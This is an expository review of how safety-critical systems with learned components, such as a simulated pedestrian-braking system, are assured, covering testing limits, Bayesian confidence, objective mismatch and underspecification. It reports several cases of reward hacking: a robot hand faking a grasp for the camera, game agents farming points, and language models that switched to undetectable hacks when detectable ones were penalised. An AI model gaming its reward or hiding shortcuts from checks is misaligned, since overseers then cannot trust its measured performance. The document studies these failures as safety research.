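# Assuring Safety-Critical Systems That Contain Machine-Learned Components

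## How safety-critical software is assured and why testing is not enough

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people, destroy property or damage the environment. Aircraft, cars, medical devices and nuclear power stations are standard examples. Software has controlled parts of these systems for decades, and engineers and regulators have developed a slow, expensive and on the whole very successful process for deciding when people may rely on it. That process was designed for conventional software, which people write to meet stated requirements. Manufacturers now combine such software with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from code written line by line.

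Assurance means using evidence and argument to justify the claim that a system will fail dangerously no more often than a stated bound. Certification is the formal acceptance by an authority or assessor that a system meets the rules that apply to it. Both get harder when lives depend on a learned component, even in a small system.

### A car that brakes for pedestrians

In a car with automatic emergency braking, a camera behind the windscreen might deliver ten pictures a second. A pedestrian detector, a neural network trained on labelled pictures, draws a box around each person it finds. A tracker links the boxes from one picture to the next and estimates how far away the person is and how fast the gap is closing. A brake controller calculates the time left before impact and applies the brakes when that time gets too short. The tracker and the brake controller are conventional code rather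 than learned components.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of nearly this design. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its makers warn against putting it in a real vehicle. It also has a radar, which tracks objects ahead and activates the detector only when something is on a collision course. Its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system has to work, is deliberately narrow: a single-lane country road, clear daylight with the sun overhead, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a top speed of 70 km/h. The safety argument for the detector still took 34 separate documents, data sets and test results.

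The system can miss a pedestrian or brake when nothing is there. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but one where an attentive driver can still avoid a collision by braking. A driver can do almost nothing when the car brakes hard for no reason.

Every part of this system has written requirements. Engineers can state what the tracker and the brake controller must output for any given input, but for the detector they state how often it should be right. SMIRK's detector must reach 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres and miss no more than 7% of them within 50 metres. It must also recognise upright people of any size or appearance. Nobody has written a requirement that describes what a pedestrian looks like in an image.

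### Faults, errors and failures

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out the fixed meanings that engineers give to "failure", "fault" and "error". A failure is a departure from specified or expected behaviour. A fault is the cause of a failure, such as a broken part or a design mistake. The fault leads to failure through an error, which is a wrong value in the system's internal state. Suppose a programmer mistakenly has the tracker read kilometres per hour as metres per second. The mistake is a fault, and the resulting closing speed, 3.6 times too high, is an error. The error leads to a failure if the car brakes hard for someone it would never have reached, but not if other code rejects the speed in time. A component's failure can also be a fault in the larger system, as when a car's detector misses a pedestrian.

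Failures also differ in origin. Random failures come from physical chance and wear, such as when a brake valve sticks or a chip burns out. Systematic failures come from the design, so they recur in every copy of the product whenever the circumstances are the same. Software failures are systematic. A spare brake valve protects against the first one sticking, but a spare copy of the same detector, shown the same picture, can be expected to miss the same person. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) explains that probability still applies to software failures because nobody knows in advance which inputs will occur or which of them will cause the program to fail.

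### One requirement, from the road to the code

Conventional assurance depends on understanding how the system works. Engineers first look for hazards, write safety requirements that remove or reduce them, and argue that those requirements are the right ones. They then check three properties, which Bloomfield and Rushby call intent, correctness and innocuity. Intent means that the specification, which describes how the system will do its job, is correct and complete with respect to the requirements. Correctness means that the implementation is correct and complete with respect to the specification. Innocuity means that any part of the implementation that did not come from a requirement does no unacceptable harm. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a team that installs a whole mathematical library to get a few trigonometric functions, and must then show that the rest of the library does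 no unacceptable harm.

SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The specification defines "imminent" as less than four seconds to impact if the car and object keep their present motion. At 70 km/h a car covers about 78 metres in that time. Checking intent means showing that this leaves room to stop or slow down, which Borg and colleagues did by calculating braking distances at different speeds. The code for this part only divides distance by closing speed, compares the result with four, and passes the answer on, so a reviewer can check it against the specification in minutes. A tester can try 3.9 seconds and 4.1 seconds, a person walking away from the car, and a closing speed of zero, which makes the division undefined. Goodloe explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that tests of the most critical aircraft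 software must drive every decision in the code to each of its possible outcomes. At the end, an engineer can trace any line to the requirement it serves.

The same requirement can be traced only part of the way into the detector. "Collision with a pedestrian" becomes "recognise pedestrians whenever the radar gives less than four seconds", which becomes the percentages above. These lead to requirements on the data: the pictures must show people at distances from 10 to 100 metres, at every angle, and of all the types that occur in the operational design domain. To meet these requirements, Borg and colleagues took eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue, which had no girls and no female road workers. They used three of the figures in the data for developing the model and the other five for testing. Training then adjusted the network's weights, about 7.5 million numbers, and the tracing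 stops there because nobody can tell which requirement a given weight serves.

None of the three checks can proceed at this point. To check intent, an engineer would need a specification of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Goodloe similarly asks what the specification of a hummingbird would be, given gigabytes of examples. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that the data are the specification, and that it will always be incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. Engineers can then check correctness only by trying more pictures. They can choose test pictures that activate every neuron in the network, but Goodloe considers that easy to achieve and not very meaningful.

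Innocuity is the hardest property to establish for the detector. In the tracker, the material that no requirement called for is a leftover library. In the detector, it could be everything, since all the weights came from data. The National Academies report describes a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. A pedestrian detector that relied on crosswalk stripes in the same way would have the kind of unrequested behaviour that an innocuity check is meant to catch, and engineers have no dependable way to find such behaviour by inspecting the weights.

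Engineers can check a learned component if they can specify what it must do. Goodloe gives the example of aircraft collision avoidance, which engineers know how to build by conventional means and can therefore specify. Perception is the hard case because its only specification is a set of examples.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the software against its safety requirements. The accidents trace back to the requirements themselves. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a single faulty sensor. Getting the requirements right, the difficult part of the job, is no easier with a learned component, and industry loses the control it had over verification.

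Engineers collect this reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a top claim about the system to subclaims and evidence. For the braking system, code reviews, analyses and tests that trace to requirements can support the claims about the tracker and the controller. The evidence for the detector is mostly test results, so the case depends on how much those results can support.

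### The arithmetic of testing

Aviation authorities require that a catastrophic failure, one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the entire operating life of all aircraft of a type. A modern type makes some 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each. From this, Bloomfield and Rushby derive the usual limit of no more than about one such failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about one chance in ten of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

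Suppose a system has run for n hours without failing, and the person judging it knows nothing else about it. Littlewood and Strigini assume that failures arrive at some constant but unknown rate, and they represent ignorance by giving no rate a head start over another. The probability that the system will run for a further t hours without failing is then

n / (n + t).

By this formula, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To establish an even chance of 10⁹ hours without failure, an assessor must first observe 10⁹ such hours, which would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running in parallel. A 90% chance would require nine times as much testing.

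Minor details of the set-up can be disputed. Classical statistics, for example, defines confidence differently, but Littlewood and Strigini find that its answer is generally within a factor of ten of theirs, and the gap to be closed is several factors of ten.

Fixing bugs as they appear does not help enough either. Littlewood and Strigini report that when a command and control system under test reached its 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures it had achieved by then. By the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to 70. Testing finds the common bugs early, and each later one takes more testing to find and improves the system less when fixed. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

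In a retrospective newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing now makes very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt then shifts to whether the simulator and the software that judges each test can be trusted. They also complain that readers keep wrongly crediting them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, when the limit depends on the system and the evidence. For a modest target, such as one failure in a thousand uses, testing alone might be enough, although Bloomfield and Rushby warn that even then the tests must be a genuinely random sample of real operating conditions.

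### What prior confidence buys

Airliners have an excellent safety record, so something besides testing must justify confidence in their software. The limits on what testing can show apply when the assessor knows nothing else about the software. An assessor who has seen the three checks done well already has a good deal of other evidence before testing begins.

Assessors can use conservative Bayesian inference to take that knowledge into account without overstating it. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend one. The conservative version needs only a partial statement, such as "I am 95% confident that this system has no dangerous faults". Of all the priors that fit the statement, it uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

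Bloomfield and Rushby's example has exactly that 95%, and they conclude that n clean hours make another 10n clean hours likely. A short calculation shows where the tenfold gain comes from. Let c be the confidence that the system has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, let u be the chance that it would nevertheless get through n hours of testing cleanly. After n clean hours, the probability of a further kn clean hours is

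(c + (1 − c)uᵏ⁺¹) / (c + (1 − c)u).

Because u is unknown, the assessor assumes the value that gives the worst result. That value describes a fault rare enough to be missed in testing but common enough to cause a failure later. When k is 10, the worst-case result is about 96% for c = 0.95, about 60% for c = 0.5 and about 16% for c = 0.1.

Bootstrapping extends this gain over time. A new product does not need 10⁹ hours of proven safety on its first day, because few copies exist. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose 10⁵ hours of operation in the first year. With the tenfold multiplier, 10⁴ hours of testing are enough to support the first year's claim, and that much testing is feasible. If the first year passes without failures, it supports a claim for more hours of operation in the second year, and so on.

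The amount of testing needed depends heavily on how confident the assessor already is in the system's safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to justify 95% confidence that they are as safe as American drivers, who had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Classical statistics gives 275 million miles. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who starts out 10% confident of that needs 476 million.

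Even a small chance that a safety claim is wrong can also account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025), in workshop slides, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, and the other 10% have a probability of 10⁻². Someone boarding a newly certified type, with no other information, would face a risk of up to about 10⁻³, nearly all of it from the 10% chance that the assurance was wrong.

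Zhao and colleagues start from a prior that a learned component could in principle meet, which is confidence that its failure rate is below some target. This is weaker than confidence that the component is free of faults, which no one can have in the pedestrian detector. The National Academies report concludes that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect, and SMIRK's own requirements allow for missed pedestrians. To justify the weaker prior, Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, after passing similar checks, proved sound over long service. Flight-control code has a long history to draw on. The checks that would justify putting a detector in such a class cannot be completed, because engineers cannot inspect learned weights as they inspect conventional code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% in their example could come from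 simple conventional safety channels that back up the learned parts, since engineers can still inspect that software.

### Can a large fleet supply the missing hours?

There are far more cars than aircraft. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, accumulate 10⁹ hours in under three years. One could argue that the 115,000-year figure therefore applies only to small test programmes, and that a big manufacturer can simply wait for its cars to accumulate the hours.

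People in or near those cars are at risk in the meantime. Bloomfield and Rushby relay a similar criticism from Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles. He rejects bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulating experience, accepts it when justified prior confidence comes first, and points out that early users carry more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby concede the last point but reply that the arrangement is still ethical if the early risk is low enough to be tolerable in its own right. That seems fair, but it doesn't support the fleet objection, since only prior confidence can show that the early risk is tolerable.

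Worst-case results from the formula above support Koopman's argument. Suppose an assessor requires at least a 95% chance that further operation will be clean. A million clean hours then support between five and six million more if the assessor had 92% prior confidence that the system has no dangerous fault, but only about 48,000 more if that confidence was 10%. At 10%, a manufacturer could not justify running a fleet of the same size for another year, let alone doubling it.

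Fleet hours are also useful evidence only if future operation resembles past operation, and car makers change their software often. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million clean miles, just enough to support the claim above, and is then updated. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse than the old, supporting the claim takes another 19 million clean miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it takes about 170 million, more than twice what the original version needed. Moving the car to a different city has the same effect.

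An emergency brake spends nearly all its time with no one in front of it, so most of a fleet's operating hours provide good evidence about unnecessary braking but almost no evidence about missed pedestrians. When the driver brakes first, a miss may leave no trace in the fleet's records. When the system brakes and nobody gets hurt, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to determine whether braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that count failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

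Fleet data still has value. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults in service makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the repairs are imperfect. Airlines and regulators have worked this way for decades. But the decision to sell a car comes before its fleet exists, so the case for the detector depends on what grounds there already are for trusting it.

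### Four causes of trouble

Developers' most common evidence that a learned component is safe is a good score on a held-out test, which uses data from the same source as the training data but kept out of training. A component with a good score can still behave unsafely on the road for four reasons. First, the training objective, the numerical quantity that training minimises or maximises, can differ from the safety requirement, so a model can score well and still fail in situations where failure can be fatal. Second, the training pipeline can be underspecified, meaning that it can return many models that do equally well on the held-out test but behave differently elsewhere. Third, randomness and numerical non-determinism during inference, when the trained model is run on an input to get an output, can make the same model give different answers for the same picture. Fourth, there can be exogenous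 deployment effects, which are changes in a component's behaviour caused by something outside the trained model, such as the chip, compiler, camera or weather.

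## Training objectives that differ from safety requirements

A neural network such as the pedestrian detector starts with more or less random weights. For each training picture, a formula called the loss function compares the network's output with the label a person gave the picture, and returns a larger number the further apart they are. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the average of these numbers. That average is the training objective, and it can fall steadily while the detector remains unsafe.

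### Average loss and bounded harm

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define the quantity that training tries to make small, the expected risk, as

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

Here f is the model, X is a picture, Y is its correct label, ℓ is the loss function, and E is the average over everything that the source of the training data could produce. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so developers minimise the loss on the training pictures and then estimate the risk on held-out pictures. D'Amour and colleagues describe a good test result as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the same source, so a good result does not guarantee performance on any particular kind of picture.

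Suppose someone sorts the pictures by scene. If scene s makes up a share p(s) of the pictures, the model gets a fraction e(s) of them wrong, and every error counts as one, the expected risk is

R(f) = Σ p(s) e(s).

A safety requirement looks more like a pair of limits:

Σ q(s) e(s) h(s) ≤ H, and e(s) ≤ b(s) for every dangerous scene s.

Each error is now multiplied by h(s), the harm it is likely to do. The term q(s) is how often the scene occurs on the road, which may differ from how often it occurs in the data. Each dangerous scene also has its own limit b(s), so good results in other scenes cannot make up for bad ones there. SMIRK's requirement to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres is one such limit.

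Take a test set of 10,000 frames, of which 50 show a pedestrian at night, and two detectors with the following errors.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 frames | 100 errors (1.0%) | 120 errors (1.2%) |
| 50 frames with a pedestrian at night | 40 errors (80%) | 2 errors (4%) |
| Other 9,950 frames | 60 errors (0.6%) | 118 errors (1.2%) |

A developer who chooses by accuracy will pick Model A, at 99.0% against 98.8%, which misses four out of five pedestrians at night. Getting every night frame right would raise a model's accuracy by at most half a percentage point, so working on those frames does little to improve the score. The National Academies report describes this as the normal behaviour of statistical learning, which reaches a low overall error rate by accepting worse performance on rare cases to improve performance on common ones.

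The ranking of the two models also depends on the mix of frames. If 80 of the 10,000 frames had shown pedestrians at night, and each model had kept its error rates, B would have had the higher accuracy. The National Academies report describes a similar problem in medicine, where an imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital has a higher error rate at a hospital with a different mix of patients, such as military veterans.

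B has not passed a safety test either. Two misses in 50 independent frames are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The frames may not be independent, since a camera that takes ten pictures a second can produce 50 pictures of the same person in five seconds.

### Labels that stand in for the facts

The labels used to train a person detector record what annotators saw, but the safety requirement concerns who was actually there. A person in dark clothes at night is hard for both the detector and the annotator to see. If the annotator draws no box, training penalises the detector for finding that person. If the same annotators labelled the held-out test set, the test counts such correct detections as false alarms, so it cannot expose the problem.

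A training label can differ greatly from the fact it stands for. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a robot hand to grasp objects. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to success, and the robot learned from their choices. It learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the viewers judge depth.

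Even with perfect labels for single frames, the training objective would differ from the safety requirement, which concerns collisions. If ten missed frames are spread over ten encounters, the tracker loses a tenth of a second in each. If all ten occur in a row during one encounter, it loses a full second, in which a car at 70 km/h covers 19 metres. Both cases score the same on a frame-by-frame test. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) relays an urgent call for research relating models' performance metrics to the safety metrics of whole systems. It adds that ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, presupposes system-level requirements but doesn't connect them to the analysis of the model.

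### Clues that hold only in the training data

Some image features predict the label well in the training data but not in use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues of a network that diagnosed skin lesions from photographs. The network relied strongly on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn marks around lesions they judged cancerous. In use, the network is supposed to inform the doctor's judgement, so the doctor may not have marked the skin yet.

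More training on the same photographs would not have helped. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, in which case the ink carries information about the diagnosis and the model with the lowest expected risk has to use it. D'Amour and colleagues call this conflict between the best possible score and the desired behaviour a structural failure mode. Underspecification involves no such conflict, because a well-behaved model could score just as well.

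Shortcut learning occurs when a model succeeds in a way that its developers did not intend. The snow behind the bears was a shortcut, and crosswalk stripes could be one for the pedestrian detector. A held-out test contains the same clues as the training data, so a model that uses them still scores well. The National Academies report recommends changing the backgrounds of test pictures to see whether the output changes, and altering training pictures in the same way to break the accidental link between background and label.

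### Objectives that reward a guess

Suppose the camera picks up a blurred shape that has a 30% chance of being a person. A detector scored on accuracy does best to report nothing, because it will be right seven times out of ten. If a missed pedestrian costs M and a false alarm costs F, reporting the shape is the cheaper choice whenever the chance that it is a person exceeds

F / (F + M).

When a miss is 20 times as costly as a false alarm, that threshold is just under 5%.

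When a detector is uncertain, gathering more information is often better than committing to either answer. If a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies report recommends slowing down and moving closer until it can. The brake controller can do this only if the detector reports its uncertainty, and a plain accuracy score does not reward reporting it.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same incentive in language models, which often state falsehoods confidently when they could answer "I don't know". If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit. The paper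 proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer (nine points at a threshold of 90%), so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. The paper also reports an experiment with a double-checking method, in which four models from different companies answered every question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that double-checking reduced wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions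 and correct answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who selects on accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, including the penalty for wrong answers, double-checking improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested.

It is less clear how much of the problem comes from the incentive. Some wrong answers come from ignorance. By Kalai and colleagues' analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that they name both inability and incentive as causes but do not separate the two by experiment.

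Changing the scoring rule may not be enough for models that developers have already trained. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. When the penalty was 100 points, a model should have answered only if it was more than 99% sure, yet the models almost never abstained. Wang and colleagues then applied the right threshold outside the model, using its stated confidence to decide whether it should answer. On a set of very hard questions, this improved the average score of all ten models they list, in one case from −0.69 to almost zero. All ten averages were still negative, so a system that always abstained would have scored higher.

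The 2026 article by Kalai's group found that models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, but at the higher penalties all four were so overconfident that they too would have scored better by never answering. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, which may explain why the models adjusted in one study and hardly at all in the other. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o abstains more often when its confidence is lower, even without a stated threshold. Together, these results suggest that the models have usable information about their own uncertainty but adjust poorly to the penalty for an error. An engineer would do better to set the threshold in conventional code outside the model, after checking that the stated confidence matches the actual error rate.

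### Rewards that a robot can satisfy in the wrong way

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Reward hacking means obtaining the reward in an effective but unintended way. Dharna and colleagues explain that developers often have to reward a proxy because the real goal is reached too rarely to learn from or is too hard to specify. For example, programs almost never win the computer game NetHack, so developers trained them on the game's score instead, and many of them stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points. Fatal collisions are also too rare to learn from directly, so a driving program has to learn from a substitute.

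The substitute can itself be a learned model. *CriticHack* (2026) studied reward models that use camera images to score how well a robot has carried out an instruction. Developers usually trust such a model if it tells successes from failures and if the robot succeeds more often as training proceeds. In one experiment, a robot program trained to open a drawer passed the second check because its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but it also acted on the wrong object more often. The same happened with a second reward model and in a test on a physical robot.

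This happened because the reward model scored some failures higher than others. Suppose a robot earns 0.1 for touching nothing, 0.5 for opening the wrong thing and 0.9 for opening the drawer. Success scores highest, as it should, but training still turns some attempts that touched nothing into attempts that open the wrong thing, because those score higher. Opening the wrong thing may be harmless in a kitchen, but a robot that does nothing is usually safer than one that confidently does the wrong thing, and the success rate counts both as failures.

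*CriticHack* describes a way to predict the problem from the robot's attempts before training starts. It also proposes a repair that redraws the camera images with every object not named in the instruction put back, then scores the attempt again. This removed the increase in wrong-object failures on both tasks studied and on the physical robot. It is hard to say how common such problems are in robotics. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, concludes that researchers have barely begun to measure how far a robot program can exploit a learned judge before the judge's score stops tracking the task. Reports of each reward model's resistance to exploitation come from its own developers.

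### Changing the objective

The simplest remedy is to weight errors by severity. In the two-detector example, if a missed pedestrian at night counts as w ordinary errors, Model A's weighted total is 60 + 40w and Model B's is 118 + 2w, so Model B is better when w is above about 1.53. Almost any sensible weight would therefore be enough to choose between these two trained models. Choosing a weight for training is harder, because it also determines how many false alarms the detector gives, and so how often the car brakes needlessly. A weighted average also still allows a bad result in one scene if enough good results offset it.

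Constraints rule out that exchange. NAVSIM, a benchmark for programs that plan a car's path, combines both approaches in a score that developers also use as a training reward. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) gives the formula for its first version:

score = (no at-fault collision) × (stays on the road) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12.

Each term lies between 0 and 1, and a zero for collisions or for leaving the road makes the whole score zero. The remaining terms can offset one another. A comfortable drive that makes full progress but leaves too little time to avoid an impact gets zero for time to collision and scores 7/12 overall. A car that never moves also scores 7/12 if it gets full marks for time to collision and comfort.

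*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) used the benchmark's second version directly as a reward and found that it can give sparse learning signals and unstable training. Because of the benchmark's hard limits, a plan that leaves the road by a few centimetres and a plan that hits another car can both score zero, so the reward does not indicate which was closer to acceptable. A limit that works well for judging a finished system may therefore be a poor training objective.

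In worst-group training, developers divide the data into groups and train the model to lower the highest group error rate instead of the average. Model A's worst group has an error rate of 80% and Model B's has 4%, so B does better on this objective without anyone choosing a weight. However, worst-group training cannot make up for missing data. A network with millions of weights can fit 50 night pictures perfectly. That group's training loss is then close to zero and no longer influences training, even if the network would miss a person in a new night picture. The National Academies report therefore calls for developers to engineer the training data, collecting enough for each scene to reach the accuracy that scene requires.

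Weighting and grouping do little to stop a model from relying on a misleading clue that appears throughout the data. For this problem, D'Amour and colleagues point to methods that look for relationships that hold across data from several environments. For example, if some clinics mark suspicious lesions with ink and others do not, the link between ink and cancer varies by clinic, while the link between a lesion's shape and cancer should be more stable. These methods don't help if every clinic uses ink in the same way, because nothing in the data then distinguishes the two links.

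### What someone has to know beforehand

All of these remedies require someone to know in advance what could go wrong. A developer can give extra weight to pedestrians at night only after identifying night as a separate case and labelling the frames. Groups have the same weakness. A catalogue with one group for pedestrians and another for cyclists has no obvious place for a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road. An Uber test car killed a woman who was doing this in 2018. The repair in *CriticHack* needs no labels, but its designers still had to realise that a robot might act on the wrong object.

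Penalising the failures that developers can detect may encourage others. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) trained language models on tasks where some forms of reward hacking were detectable and others were not. When training penalised the detectable forms, the models learned to use the undetectable ones at a high rate. The settings were deliberately simple and did not involve vehicles, but the mechanism does not depend on language, because penalising one shortcut leaves any equally rewarded shortcut available.

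The National Academies report therefore starts with hazard analysis. Engineers divide the operational domain into a catalogue of scenarios, including weather, road layout and who might be present, before setting the data and accuracy requirements for each learned component. The catalogue is supposed to be exhaustive, but the report notes that engineers cannot check all the assumptions behind it before deployment, such as whether the data vary in every way that will matter. It suggests having several teams write the requirements independently and treating close agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement is weaker evidence if the teams have worked on the same kinds of cars and roads, because they may have left out the same scenarios.

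## Underspecification: equally accurate models that behave differently

Training can leave a detector's behaviour undetermined even when the training objective matches the safety requirement. The training code uses random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the pictures, and a number called the random seed determines those numbers. A developer who trains twice on the same pictures with different seeds gets two different networks. Both may score 98.8% on the held-out test while one finds people in fog far more often than the other.

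D'Amour and colleagues define the problem in terms of the pipeline, meaning the data, network design, training code and settings that together produce a model. Let F be the set of models that the network design can represent, R(f) the expected risk of model f, R* the lowest risk in F, and ε a difference too small to matter. The near-equally good models are then

F* = {f ∈ F : R(f) ≤ R* + ε}.

A pipeline is underspecified if it can return many members of F* that behave differently in ways that matter to the user. A held-out test cannot distinguish between them, because they all have practically the same risk. Which one the pipeline returns depends on details that nobody treats as design decisions, such as the seed.

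### An epidemic with two explanations

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the definition with a standard model of epidemics, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. If s and i are the shares who are susceptible and infected, then

ds/dt = −βsi and di/dt = βsi − i/D.

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect each day if everyone were susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D per day.

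Suppose early case counts grow at a rate of 0.25 a day, so infections double in a little under three days. Many pairs of values fit this rate, including these two.

| | β = 0.5, D = 4 days | β = 0.35, D = 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth per day | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Growth per day once 1% are no longer susceptible | 0.245 | 0.2465 |
| People each early case infects (βD) | 2 | 3.5 |
| Share of population infected at the peak | 15% | 36% |
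| Early growth per day if people halve their contacts | 0 | 0.075 |

Infections peak when s falls to 1/(βD), and the share infected then is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD), which gives the 15% and the 36%. A program that fits the model to early counts has only one equation, β − 1/D = 0.25, for two unknowns, so the β and D it returns depend on its starting values. A few more days of data hardly help, because even after 1% of the population has caught the disease, the two growth rates differ by only 0.0015 a day, which the noise in real case counts would hide.

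A health authority needs to know which pair is right, because halving contacts at the start would stop the first epidemic from growing, but the second would still double about every nine days. Doctors could settle the question by measuring how long patients stay infectious, which is information from outside the case counts.

### Telling it apart from similar problems

Testing on held-out pictures reveals an overfitted model, which does well on its training pictures and badly on held-out ones, but every model in F* passes that test.

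Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the conditions of use. It often exposes underspecification, but it can also do harm when a model is not underspecified. Suppose several detectors retrained with the same pipeline are tested with a new camera. If every detector loses ten points of accuracy, the shift alone explains the loss. If some lose two points and others eighteen, the pipeline also does not determine how a detector will behave with the new camera. Retraining also helps to identify structural failures, because in those cases every high-scoring model uses the misleading clue, such as the surgical ink around skin lesions.

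Software engineers also use "underspecified" for a written task that omits something the programmer needs to know. A clearly written requirement to detect people in fog can still have no effect on training if neither the data nor the loss function reflects it. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested language models on incomplete versions of written programming tasks. On the MBPP benchmark, the models wrote ten programs that all behaved the same way for 50.3% to 73.0% of the incomplete tasks, so agreement among the programs was poor evidence that the task description was complete. Agreement among a few retrained detectors is similarly weak evidence that the data determine their behaviour, because the detectors may share a preference that comes from the network design.

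Statisticians have a closely related idea called the Rashomon set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as all the models whose error on a test set is within ε of a reference model's. Nobody can list the whole set for a neural network, so *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) studies only the models that actual training runs reach. It also distinguishes models that give different predictions from models that rely on different input features, which matters when engineers try to explain a decision.

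Predictive multiplicity means that models in the Rashomon set give different answers for the same case. Two detectors that each get 1% of 10,000 frames wrong can disagree on up to 200 of them. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) illustrates an extreme case where two language models both score 60% but agree on only 20% of cases, the lowest overlap possible at that accuracy on a yes-or-no task. Such disagreements can occur on ordinary test data and may follow no pattern. D'Amour and colleagues are more concerned with systematic differences in a behaviour that the application requires.

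### Retraining with a new seed

In their experiments, they train a model several times with the same pipeline, changing only the random seed or some equally arbitrary choice, and confirm that the resulting models score about equally well on the held-out test. They then run stress tests, each of which checks a behaviour that the held-out test does not. If scores vary much more on a stress test than on the held-out test, the pipeline does not determine that behaviour.

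In one experiment, researchers trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Average accuracy on the ordinary test was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points between models. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The fall in the average comes from distribution shift, since it affected all fifty models, while the twentyfold increase in standard deviation is the sign of underspecification.

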